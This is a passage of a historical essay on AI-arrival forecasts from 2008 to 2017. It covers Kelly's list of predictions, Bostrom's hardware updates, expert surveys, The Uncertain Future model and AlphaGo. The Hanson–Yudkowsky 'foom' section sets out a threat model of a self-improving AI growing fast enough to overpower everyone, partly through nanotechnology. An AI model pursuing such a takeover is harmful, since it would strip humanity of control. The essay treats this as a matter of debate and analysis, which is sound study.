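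This removes the main support for his earliest dates, which relied on the institute hurrying. Without that, his earlier reasoning pointed back towards 2020. It doesn't imply that AI is further away, since other people might build it carelessly.

Yudkowsky's view of uploading had also reversed. In 2000 he had dismissed it as hopelessly slow. After one of the institute's Singularity Summits, a workshop participant reported that almost everyone at the workshop, including Yudkowsky, hoped uploads would come before human-level AI.

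### Kevin Kelly's list

In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly revisited the old dates in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He suspected that people who predicted the Singularity were really predicting their own rescue from death. The idea came from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues there expected to upload their minds and live forever. For a talk in 1993, Maes gathered as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and compared their dates with the years the predictors would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

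Kelly and a researcher collected all the Singularity predictions they could find and charted them against the forecasters' birth dates. In half of the predictions, the Singularity came within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. Based on this, Kelly proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

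This pattern is much weaker than the one Maes reported. A forty-year-old who expects the Singularity in fifty years would be ninety when it came, which fits Kelly's limit of 100 but not Maes's match with the age of seventy. The pattern also held for only half of the predictions, not "most", although Kelly found that it was stronger among predictions from the last fifty years.

The list gave a single year for each person, without references. In a later online discussion, a participant who knew several of the people on the list objected that the years ranged from misleading to grossly misleading. The table shows four of these years.

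| Forecaster | Year on Kelly's list | What the forecaster had said |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 2004 | A broad distribution over the 21st century, with much of the probability later still |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2005 | 2005 to 2020, most likely 2008 to 2015; since withdrawn |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | 2070 | On another occasion, most likely 5 to 500 years |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2045 | 2045, but with uploading and life extension in the decade before |

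The list's date of 2004 for Bostrom probably comes from his 1998 paper, which gives that year as the earliest in which a supercomputer might match the lower estimate of the brain's computing power. If so, the list presented the most optimistic date for one ingredient as a forecast of the whole event. For Yudkowsky, the list gave only the early end of a range. The critic compared this to hearing that between 100 and 500 people attended an event and reporting that 100 did.

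The corrections don't refute Kelly's law. Yudkowsky would have been about forty in 2020, so the late end of his range fits the law as well as the early end. But he would have been in his mid-twenties in 2005, and Bostrom about thirty in 2004, so neither year supports the idea that people place the Singularity just before their own deaths. The critic also thought the search had missed people who expected superintelligence long after their deaths, or who wrote about it without using the word "Singularity". He suggested emailing living forecasters to ask for a probability for each period, or at least an 80% range. He also suggested choosing them on some basis other than having made a striking prediction.

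### Bostrom's forecast after ten years

By 2005, supercomputers were improving about as fast as Bostrom's 1998 paper had forecast. In a postscript that October, Bostrom reported that the fastest, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This exceeded his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14, which he had expected supercomputers to reach between 2004 and 2008. The increase from 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997 took 7.4 doublings in a little under eight years, or one every twelve to thirteen months, close to the faster of the two rates he had considered. However, Blue Gene/L's speed was still only about a quarter of the 10^15 operations per second that he had reported in 2000 as IBM's plan for around 2005.

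The computing power that might be needed had grown too. A new project, Blue Brain, was trying to simulate a column of 10,000 brain cells in much greater detail than Bostrom had assumed. Simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his higher estimate. If their speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach that speed between 2022 and 2030. But researchers who had reproduced the early stages of hearing on a computer estimated 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain, the same as the estimate from vision. The hardware date therefore still depended on how much of the brain's detail a simulation needed to include.

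He had much less to report about software. In 2005 he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in March 2008 he knew of no major one, though interest in the subject had grown. None of the paper's predictions had failed, because he hadn't expected the necessary neuroscience until 2012. But anyone who had expected human-level AI as soon as computers matched the lower estimate had been wrong.

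In the 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had written "the case for" deliberately, because one could also make a case against. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, which could mean 45% or 5%. This was his first published probability for that date, so it doesn't show that he had become more doubtful since 1998.

### Kurzweil's dates and two sceptics

Ray Kurzweil's predictions, by contrast, hardly changed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He reached them by extending exponential trends in computing and many other technologies, so he keeps them as long as he believes the trends are continuing. His Singularity is a point on a curve of total computing power and doesn't depend on an AI suddenly starting to redesign itself.

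In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denied that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had. He accepted that computing power had grown exponentially, but objected to extending the trend indefinitely and assuming that medicine and brain science would follow it.

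One of Nordmann's examples of unreliable extrapolation was the speed of brain-computer interfaces. People could send 2 bits a minute through them in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the rate kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would match ordinary speech, at roughly 750 letters a minute, by about 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. Two measurements can't show which projection is right. In any case, Nordmann argued, the real limit was the intense concentration users needed to send each bit.

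Nordmann's criticism applies to Kurzweil's dates and to any other date based only on faster computers, including the one Yudkowsky worked out in 1996. It has less force against the idea of an intelligence explosion, as a reader commented under the article, because a self-improving AI doesn't require technology in general to have been speeding up beforehand. Nordmann also complained that such visions distract people from problems technology is already causing. That may be a good reason to spend less time on the Singularity, but it isn't evidence about when one might happen.

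The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with Kurzweil about AI itself. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he wrote that he didn't expect Kurzweil's Singularity by 2045, or even by 2300. If forced to guess, he would say human-level AI looked like "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though surprises were possible. His main reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for easier questions they would have to answer first. Human-level AI had many such questions, all unanswered, so nobody could tell how far away it was. He had also worked in AI as a student and found the field exciting but with a long way to go.

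Aaronson also doubted that a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold, it can simulate any other computer, only more slowly. He thought the same might hold for minds. Someone who thought ten thousand times faster would be very impressive, but others could still follow what they did by replaying it in slow motion.

When Yudkowsky replied in the comments, he gave his clearest reason in these years for distrusting dates. He wrote that AI depended on research breakthroughs and that "Moore's Law isn't going to work for doodlysquat on AI". But he thought Aaronson was also making a mistake, by treating his own ignorance of how to build an AI as knowledge that it would take a long time. Yudkowsky claimed that aeroplanes and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years off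 and when they were five years off.

This is a good reply to "centuries or millennia". But if people can't tell five years from a hundred, they should spread their probability across that whole range, and a forecast that peaks in 2008–2010 is as hard to defend as one that starts in 2300. Aaronson's argument that nobody can see the summit also supports a wide range of dates better than it supports his own guess.

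### How fast, and how local

In his longest argument of the period, Yudkowsky hardly discussed the date. From June to December 2008, he and Robin Hanson used Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate what would happen once AI could improve itself. Hanson began by listing what they agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed about how quickly it would then grow, and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. They called such a sudden rise a "foom".

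Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another and to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. He had understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, the whole AI industry might grow very fast, but no single project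 would get far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team had lacked the crucial step because it could improve its tools but not the brains using them. He thought evolution and human culture had the same limitation, since both kept producing better designs while the process of designing stayed almost unchanged. An AI that rewrote its own code, he argued, would improve that process too. As evidence that such improvements don't quickly run out, he noted that human brains have a similar design to chimpanzees' and about four times the volume, but only humans built a technological civilisation.

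He also offered some mathematics, which amounts to a continuous version of his 1996 doublings. Let s be the speed of computers. While people do the research, speed grows in proportion to itself:

ds/dt = ks

If the researchers run on the computers, they work s times as fast, so

ds/dt = ks², which gives s = 1 / (k(C − t))

Here C is the time at which s becomes infinite. If the doubling time is eighteen months and the researchers start at human speed, C is 26 months away. The 1996 version gave 36 months because the researchers sped up only at the end of each doubling. Yudkowsky meant the equation to hold only as long as the ordinary trend would have continued. Hanson replied that anyone can get infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, and they usually add up to steady exponential growth.

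Much of the disagreement was about how much an AI would have to improve. Hanson estimated that to go from unimportant to ruling the world, an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings. Doing that in a week would require one doubling every 2.8 hours. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling the AI's effectiveness, would together make it a million times better, which he considered nowhere near enough.

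Yudkowsky's own estimate was much lower. He thought that after some years of work to reach a critical point, the AI would need another two to six orders of magnitude of growth to develop nanotechnology, which would lead to further growth. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so Hanson's twenty insights would be just enough. Yudkowsky's shorter path works only if an AI that can design molecular machines can also build them and use them to overpower everyone else, so the two men disagreed about nanotechnology as well as AI. Hanson also doubted that so many insights existed. He thought AI research kept recycling a few basic designs and was short of knowledge to put into them.

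Hanson took Yudkowsky to expect a rise within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still work if the rise took two years. His case for a week was that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He thought this gap was narrow compared with the full range of operations a foom might take, so a foom would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. He called this version of the argument "pretty naive". The result depends on the range assumed. If the probability is spread evenly over the powers of ten from 10^10 to 10^20, 40% of it falls between a week and a century. If the range runs from 1 to 10^40, the share is 10%.

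The debate produced few probabilities. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single AI written by programmers would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. A reader in the same discussion mentioned a figure of more than 70% for "the AI takeoff", apparently Yudkowsky's, but didn't define the event. Hanson considered even a 1% risk serious and was glad that somebody was working on it. His figure left out many other dangers, such as wars over AI. Someone who later summarised his views online gave his estimate for all existential risk from AI as between 1% and 50%.

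In December 2008 Yudkowsky also made a bet with a commenter calling himself Unknown, who had predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to Friendliness, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true, and Unknown agreed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of having to pay is below 1%. But the bet had no deadline, and he would also keep the $10 if nobody ever built such an AI. It therefore shows how dangerous he thought a carelessly built superintelligence would be, but almost nothing about when he expected one.

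Hanson was sceptical of foom but not of rapid change. He expected the first machine minds to be uploads. Based on history, he thought it was worth watching for a transition within the next century in which economic growth would become a hundred to a thousand times faster over several years. The world economy would then double every week to every month instead of about every sixteen years, which many people would call a Singularity. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that the upload route had become less likely because machine learning had advanced much faster than uploading. By then the AI researcher Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as the main defender of a gradual takeoff.

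Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. According to Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky said the subject was what would happen "at some undetermined point in the future". He said he had no strong opinion on whether technology was accelerating, and that his argument only needed progress at some pace to produce a self-improving AI eventually. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when twenty fewer people voted. Hanson counted this as a win but thought it probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

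## 2009 to 2015: from single dates to wide probability distributions

While Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed with Hanson, some of his colleagues at the Singularity Institute were looking for a better way to forecast when AI would arrive, one that would give a probability for every year of the coming decades and the beliefs behind it. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each described a single future, and that Kurzweil gave dates without probabilities. Psychologists had found that even experts become too confident in a specific scenario if it is easy to picture. Rayhawk and colleagues expected that many people who put a probability on each step would find that the future they considered most likely had less than a 50% chance.

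### A curve from a questionnaire

Their tool was a website called The Uncertain Future. According to the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a note that accompanies the code, seven people did most of the work in the summer of 2008, and the institute announced the release on 12 December 2009. Users worked through four topics, which the opening page, The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, lists in order:

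- whether human-level AI is possible at all
- how long it will take if life carries on as usual
- what happens if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research
- what happens if people find ways to enhance human intelligence and so speed the research up

For most questions, users entered a best guess and a degree of uncertainty, and the program turned these into a curve. *A5 Math*, one of the site's technical pages, gives the calculation for AI that copies the brain. For 2030, for example, it is:

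P(brain-like AI) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by 2030) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by 2030)

The hardware probability came from three further estimates: the computing power a dollar buys, the budget of the best-funded project, and the computing power a brain-like AI needs. The project has enough hardware when the product of the first two exceeds the third. If a user's three main probabilities for 2030 are 90%, 60% and 30%, multiplying them gives a 16% chance that brain-like AI will exist by then.

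Users drew a single curve for every other kind of human-level AI, and the program combined the two with a formula from *A6 Math*:

P(any AI) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

If the other kinds have a 20% chance by 2030, the total is 33%. The subtraction avoids double counting the futures in which people build both. But the formula is correct only if the two kinds are independent, and they can't be entirely, because if human-level AI is impossible, nobody will build either. Suppose a user gives AI a 60% chance of being possible, and each kind a 50% chance by some date. The formula then gives a 75% chance that AI exists by that date, which is higher than the 60% chance that it is possible at all.

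The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges a similar problem in the model, which gives too little probability to very early and very late dates because it treats related factors as independent. If researchers have to copy every neuron, for instance, they will need both more hardware and more neuroscience.

A post titled *The Uncertain Future* linked to the site on Less Wrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and one user posted results in the comments. The user's answers implied that the chance by 2070 was 70% for brain-like AI, 90% for some kind of human-level AI, and 48% for a disaster that stops research. The 90% assumes business as usual. If disasters and AI are independent, the chance that AI arrives by 2070 and no disaster happens is 0.9 × 0.52, or 47%, so the chance that AI comes before any disaster is between 47% and 90%. The user didn't "deeply endorse"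 the numbers and felt pushed to treat 2070, when the model stops, as the end of time.

Users could also load ready-made curves, which the builders had derived from statements by well-known people. The curves were log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the number of years since 1950 follows a bell curve, leaving a long tail of late dates. The medians and probabilities below follow from the builders' settings for human-level AI that doesn't copy the brain.

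| Person | Remark | Median year | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Fully intelligent robots before 2050 | 2040 | 99% |
| Nick Bostrom | Less than 50% for superintelligence by 2033 | 2050 | 65% |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Very glad that there is still a very long way to go | 2098 | 18% |
| John McCarthy, AI pioneer | Maybe five years, maybe 500, though probably not that long | 2150 | 13% |

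The conversion could change a forecast substantially. The curve for McCarthy's 2002 remark gives his "five years" a chance of about 0.3%. Bostrom's curve gives human-level AI a 34% chance by 2033, which fits his "less than 50%", although he was talking about superintelligence. But the same curve gives a 13% chance that human-level AI already existed by 2009. It didn't, and excluding that possibility lowers the chance by 2033 to 25%.

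### What sixty years without AI imply

Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011, and Anna Salamon tried to use the years without AI as evidence. In a draft they posted for comment while writing a survey of the intelligence explosion, they counted about 60 years since the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched AI as a field, though it was really about 55. If AI has the same unknown chance p of arriving each year until it does, the chance of 60 years without it is (1 − p)^60. That is 10^-60 if p is 90%, and 0.18%, or about one in 550, if p is 10%.

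Turning this into a forecast also requires a starting probability for each weighting, which Muehlhauser and Salamon did not specify. In the table, four possible weightings start with equal probability.

| Yearly chance of AI | Chance of 60 years without it | Belief at the start | Belief after 60 years | Chance of AI in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18% | 25% | 0.07% | 96% |
| 1% | 55% | 25% | 22% | 26% |
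| 0.1% | 94% | 25% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 25% | 40% | 0.3% |

Weighting the last column by the one before it gives a 7% chance of AI in the next 30 years. Someone who starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 100% as equally plausible gets a very different answer. After n years without AI, the chance of m more years without it is then

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With n = 60 and m = 30, this is 61/91, so AI has a 33% chance of arriving within 30 years, and the median wait is 61 years. The two cases use the same evidence and differ only in their starting beliefs. Sixty years without AI nearly rule out a yearly chance of one in ten, but they are about as likely with a yearly chance of one in a thousand as with one in ten thousand. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the same point about AI arriving in 200 years and AI arriving in two million.

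Treating the years as identical tosses is also unrealistic, as a commenter pointed out. In the draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested a better method, which was to measure progress per unit of research effort instead of per year. For example, a man who digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch on the first day would need 100 days to finish it alone, but if twenty more diggers join him on the second day, they finish the rest in under five. Similarly, if the next 30 years contain twice as much AI research as the previous 60, the 33% above becomes 66%.

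They concluded that nobody should be 90% confident that AI would arrive in the coming decade, or 90% confident that it would not arrive by the end of the century. The coin supports the first claim well. For the second, they relied more on other evidence: programs had already met many goals that once seemed hard, hardware and automated science might speed up research, and copying a brain might turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem. They put little trust in anyone's gut feeling about the date, including their own. Past forecasts gave them good reason, since Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* found 95 predictions greatly inconsistent with one another.

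### Legg, Yudkowsky and Shulman

Several people in the field still had a particular year in mind, and some published it. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave one of the earliest years. At the end of 2011 he left his existing forecast for human-level AI unchanged, as a log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened first. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, based on an argument he had taken from Kurzweil.

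Yudkowsky (2013) gave his median in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page technical report. The Singularity Institute, which had just renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released the report on 29 April 2013 (MIRI, 2013). In it, Yudkowsky recast his debate with Hanson as a question about returns on investment, namely how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

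He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to k new ones on average, and with k below 1, the reaction would die out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to control it, because 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

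Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI self-improvement: it might fizzle out, speed up growth only gradually, as he thought Hanson expected, or explode. He still thought an explosion was most likely, mainly because of human evolution. He argued that natural selection hadn't needed ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, so bigger gains in intelligence had not required exponentially more work.

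Yudkowsky's median guess was that the intelligence explosion would start with an AI much better than an improved genetic algorithm (a program that designs things by imitating evolution) but significantly less capable than a very fast version of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI might be good at computer science and poor at much else. His date for an explosion could therefore come before his date for human-level AI, which Nielsen's chain of probabilities doesn't allow.

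Yudkowsky was much less sure about the timing. Computers had matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power several years early, but human-level AI had not followed. Since the date depended on many unknown quantities multiplied together, he saw no way to get strong evidence about it. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" he wrote, but added that even such ignorance corresponds to some probability distribution. In the first version, he gave his own median as "more like 2035" and that of Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, as "more like 2080". Both had very wide ranges.

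Shulman explained his reasons in an online discussion in 2013. His median was for AI that could do almost anything a person can, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress, and he placed it near the end of the century. He warned that the estimate wasn't very stable or solid. When Yudkowsky asked him for a year, he averaged several recent guesses and got 2083. He argued from the rate of progress so far:

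- Sixty years of AI research had already had the benefit of rapidly improving hardware, and he expected hardware progress to slow dramatically during the century.
- Programs for games, speech, vision and navigation were not improving much faster than before. Extending those trends suggested decades before they matched people even at many tasks far short of general intelligence.
- Genetic enhancement of researchers would come slowly. The methods might take 10 to 20 years to develop and another 10 to spread, and the children would need about 20 more to reach their most productive years.
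- Among AI researchers, mainly those in groups of enthusiasts expected human-level AI before the middle of the century.

Yudkowsky found this "enormously optimistic". He said that if he believed it, he would spend almost all his time launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a new organisation that taught people to reason better, and would write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming. To explain a world in which human-level AI did not arrive until 2120, he would have to conclude that Moore's law had nearly stopped within 10 to 20 years, that academic AI research was stagnating, that most hopes for nanotechnology were wrong, and that uploading was much harder than the researcher Anders Sandberg thought.

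Shulman didn't find these conclusions as strange as Yudkowsky did. Chip features would shrink to the size of atoms within 10 to 20 years, a natural point for Moore's law to falter, and Sandberg's own simulation of when uploading would arrive produced a wide curve centred on about 2075. Shulman extended the trends he could measure, while Yudkowsky asked how many technologies would have to fall short for AI to take so long. His list is less persuasive than it looks, because one common cause, such as a general slowdown in innovation, could explain most of those failures.

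The exchange surprised some readers, who had assumed that researchers at one small institute would have settled such a central question long before. Yudkowsky had not known Shulman's figure, although the institute's researchers had apparently discussed the subject the previous year.

### Surveys of researchers and readers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of people about when they expected advanced AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) avoided the usual terms and defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the probability that AI greatly surpassing every human in most professions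 would follow within 2 years and within 30.

The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
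| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The survey's best-known figure, 2040, depends heavily on one group. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the replies, and the medians of the other three groups lie between 2048 and 2050. People go to such conferences because they want to build human-level AI and think it worth attempting now. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives a range of 2040 to 2050, which is fairer. They also wrote that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI, but the most cited authors gave that a probability of only 50%.

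The 90% column leaves out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% question and 28 (16.5% of respondents) for the 90% question. Counting their answers as later than any date would move the overall 90% year beyond 2075.

To find out whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. Two of the three, both from the list of most cited authors, expected AI earlier than their group did. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that sceptics were missing, but three answers are far too few to rule it out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

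The survey implied a low probability for the near term. Suppose someone gave the median answer to every question and didn't think the speed of the transition depended on the date. They would give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years, so the chance of superintelligence by 2024 would be at least 1%. By 2070, it would be at least 50% × 75%, or about 37%.

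The wording of the question also mattered. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, Müller and other participants voted on when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. That question set a higher bar than doing most human professions, and many AI researchers who attended had no special interest in general AI. Comparing the 2006 and 2013 results therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more optimistic.

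Bostrom used the new results in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the respondents had put too little probability on late dates. Even assuming no disruption, a 10% chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. But he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon after human-level AI. He concluded that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. This is no more precise than his earlier estimate of less than 50% for superintelligence by 2033, and is broadly consistent with it.

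Readers of Less Wrong were more cautious than the forum's founder. In the forum's 2009 survey, which had 166 respondents, the median year for the Singularity was 2067. In 2011, with 1,090 respondents, it was 2080, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2050 to 2150. Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, asked for the year that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, assuming it happened at all. People who thought it too unlikely could leave the question blank, so a median that took into account the chance of no Singularity would have been later.

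The change of 13 years may be weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind, because the number of respondents grew more than sixfold. Some people suspected that an earlier question mentioning 2100 had drawn answers towards that year, but Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 replies and found no significant difference.

### What a wide distribution commits its author to

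Yudkowsky had already faced the complaint that he was vague about dates to avoid commitment. He had told an interviewer that he had no logical way of knowing when an intelligence explosion would happen and was reluctant to make up a date. A reader called this hypocritical, since he had criticised other people for saying "I don't know". Another reader defended him, saying that he had criticised people who refuse to give any distribution and that he seemed to have one himself, because he had once said that he split his planning effort about equally between a Singularity before roughly 2040 and a later one.

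The first reader replied that spreading the probability more widely leaves less of it in the near future, so people who do this should feel safer. This is true if the alternative is a forecast that peaks in the next decade, but a wide distribution makes the near future look more dangerous than Aaronson's "centuries or millennia" does. The reader also doubted that "50% before 2040" expressed much ignorance. The coin-toss model supports that doubt, because when it starts with all yearly chances equally plausible, it gives AI only about a 32% chance of arriving in the 29 years from 2011 to 2040.

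In 2013 a different reader asked whether there was an explicit calculation behind the 2035 median in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and what the range around it was. Yudkowsky gave neither a calculation nor a range. He suggested removing the years and saying only that his and Shulman's estimates were 45 years apart. He wrote that timing the intelligence explosion was in many ways "a huge distraction", though the probability distribution was important. The reader replied that the calculation deserved scrutiny because Yudkowsky had sometimes said the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a fair point and said they were still struggling to put things into words.

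Yudkowsky explained in the report why he called the subject a distraction. Everyone at MIRI would have loved to know how much time was left, but he expected anyone who built a formal model of the date to conclude only that they were very uncertain. He preferred questions on which research might change people's plans, such as whether an AI less capable than a person could start an explosion. That is a good argument against working for months on a timing model, but he could have published the number he already had and was using without that work.

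The gap between the two medians could affect which safety work a donor funds. Suppose, for simplicity, that Yudkowsky and Shulman were forecasting the same event and that each believed in a constant yearly chance from 2013 on. Yudkowsky's median of 2035 then implies a chance of about 3.1% a year, or 47% within 20 years. Shulman's median of 2080 implies about 1.0% a year, or 19% within 20 years. Safety research that is useful only if AI arrives in that time is therefore worth about two and a half times as much to Yudkowsky as to Shulman. A donor who trusted Shulman would have more reason to train young researchers and less reason to hurry.

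But such forecasts are very hard to test. Yudkowsky would have given a 50% chance that 2035 would pass without AI, and Shulman 80%. If it does, someone who started out undecided between them should favour Shulman by only 8 to 5. A wide distribution can therefore commit a forecaster to a definite plan with very little risk to their reputation.

The final version of the report, dated 13 September 2013, no longer gives either year. Yudkowsky wrote that his median was "forty-five years in advance of" Shulman's and that the difference was too large to ignore. Medians of 2035 and 2080 fit that description, but so do 2055 and 2100. Moving Yudkowsky's median from 2035 to 2055 lowers the chance of AI within 20 years from 47% to 28%. A donor who read only the final version therefore could not tell how urgent he thought the problem was.

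## 2016 to 2019: deep learning, a refusal to give dates, and a bet

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Two years earlier, Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that Go programs, if they kept improving at the same rate, might beat the world champion in about ten years. AlphaGo relied on deep learning, in which a large network of simple units learns from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Its win persuaded some risk advocates that human-level AI was closer than they had believed, but they rarely said how much closer.

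### What AlphaGo changed

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, wrote about takeoff rather than dates. AlphaGo had first beaten a professional in October 2015 and was beating Lee five months later. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to get from the first person on Mars to overpopulation. He also thought AlphaGo supported his side of the debate with Hanson about whether one project could get far ahead. DeepMind had overtaken all the firms that sold Go programs with one big insight and, as far as he knew, had not worked with any of them.

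In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a product a great deal in one step, but he still thought such steps were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stresses how much AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware. If DeepMind won partly by using more computers, its win still shows that a rich company can get ahead, but it is weaker evidence that a single insight can make a large difference.

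Before AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky argued in his post that AI passes through the human range so quickly that AlphaGo had been level with the best players for about "a week in late January". After the loss, he added that programs might remain partly superhuman but still beatable by people for longer than he had thought.

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to matter more than the basic design of an AI, but this program used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, admitted that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo either and had lost money betting against it. He wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".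 Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is weak evidence about systems with broad abilities. Unlike most work, Go also has exact rules and lets a program practise against itself without limit.

None of these posts gives a year. In an online discussion in early 2016, a reader paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that the news should move a significant amount of probability to before 2050. His 2013 median of 2035 already implied a probability of more than 50% before 2050.

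The clearest statement of a change came from MIRI as an organisation. In April 2017, its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that MIRI's researchers on average gave "moderately higher probability" to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. One reason was that AlphaGo had succeeded without a major new idea, so matching other human skills might also take fewer new ideas. The field was also attracting money and talent, and leading laboratories now named AGI as their goal. The researchers didn't agree on a timeline, and together they still gave a "medium-to-high probability" that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

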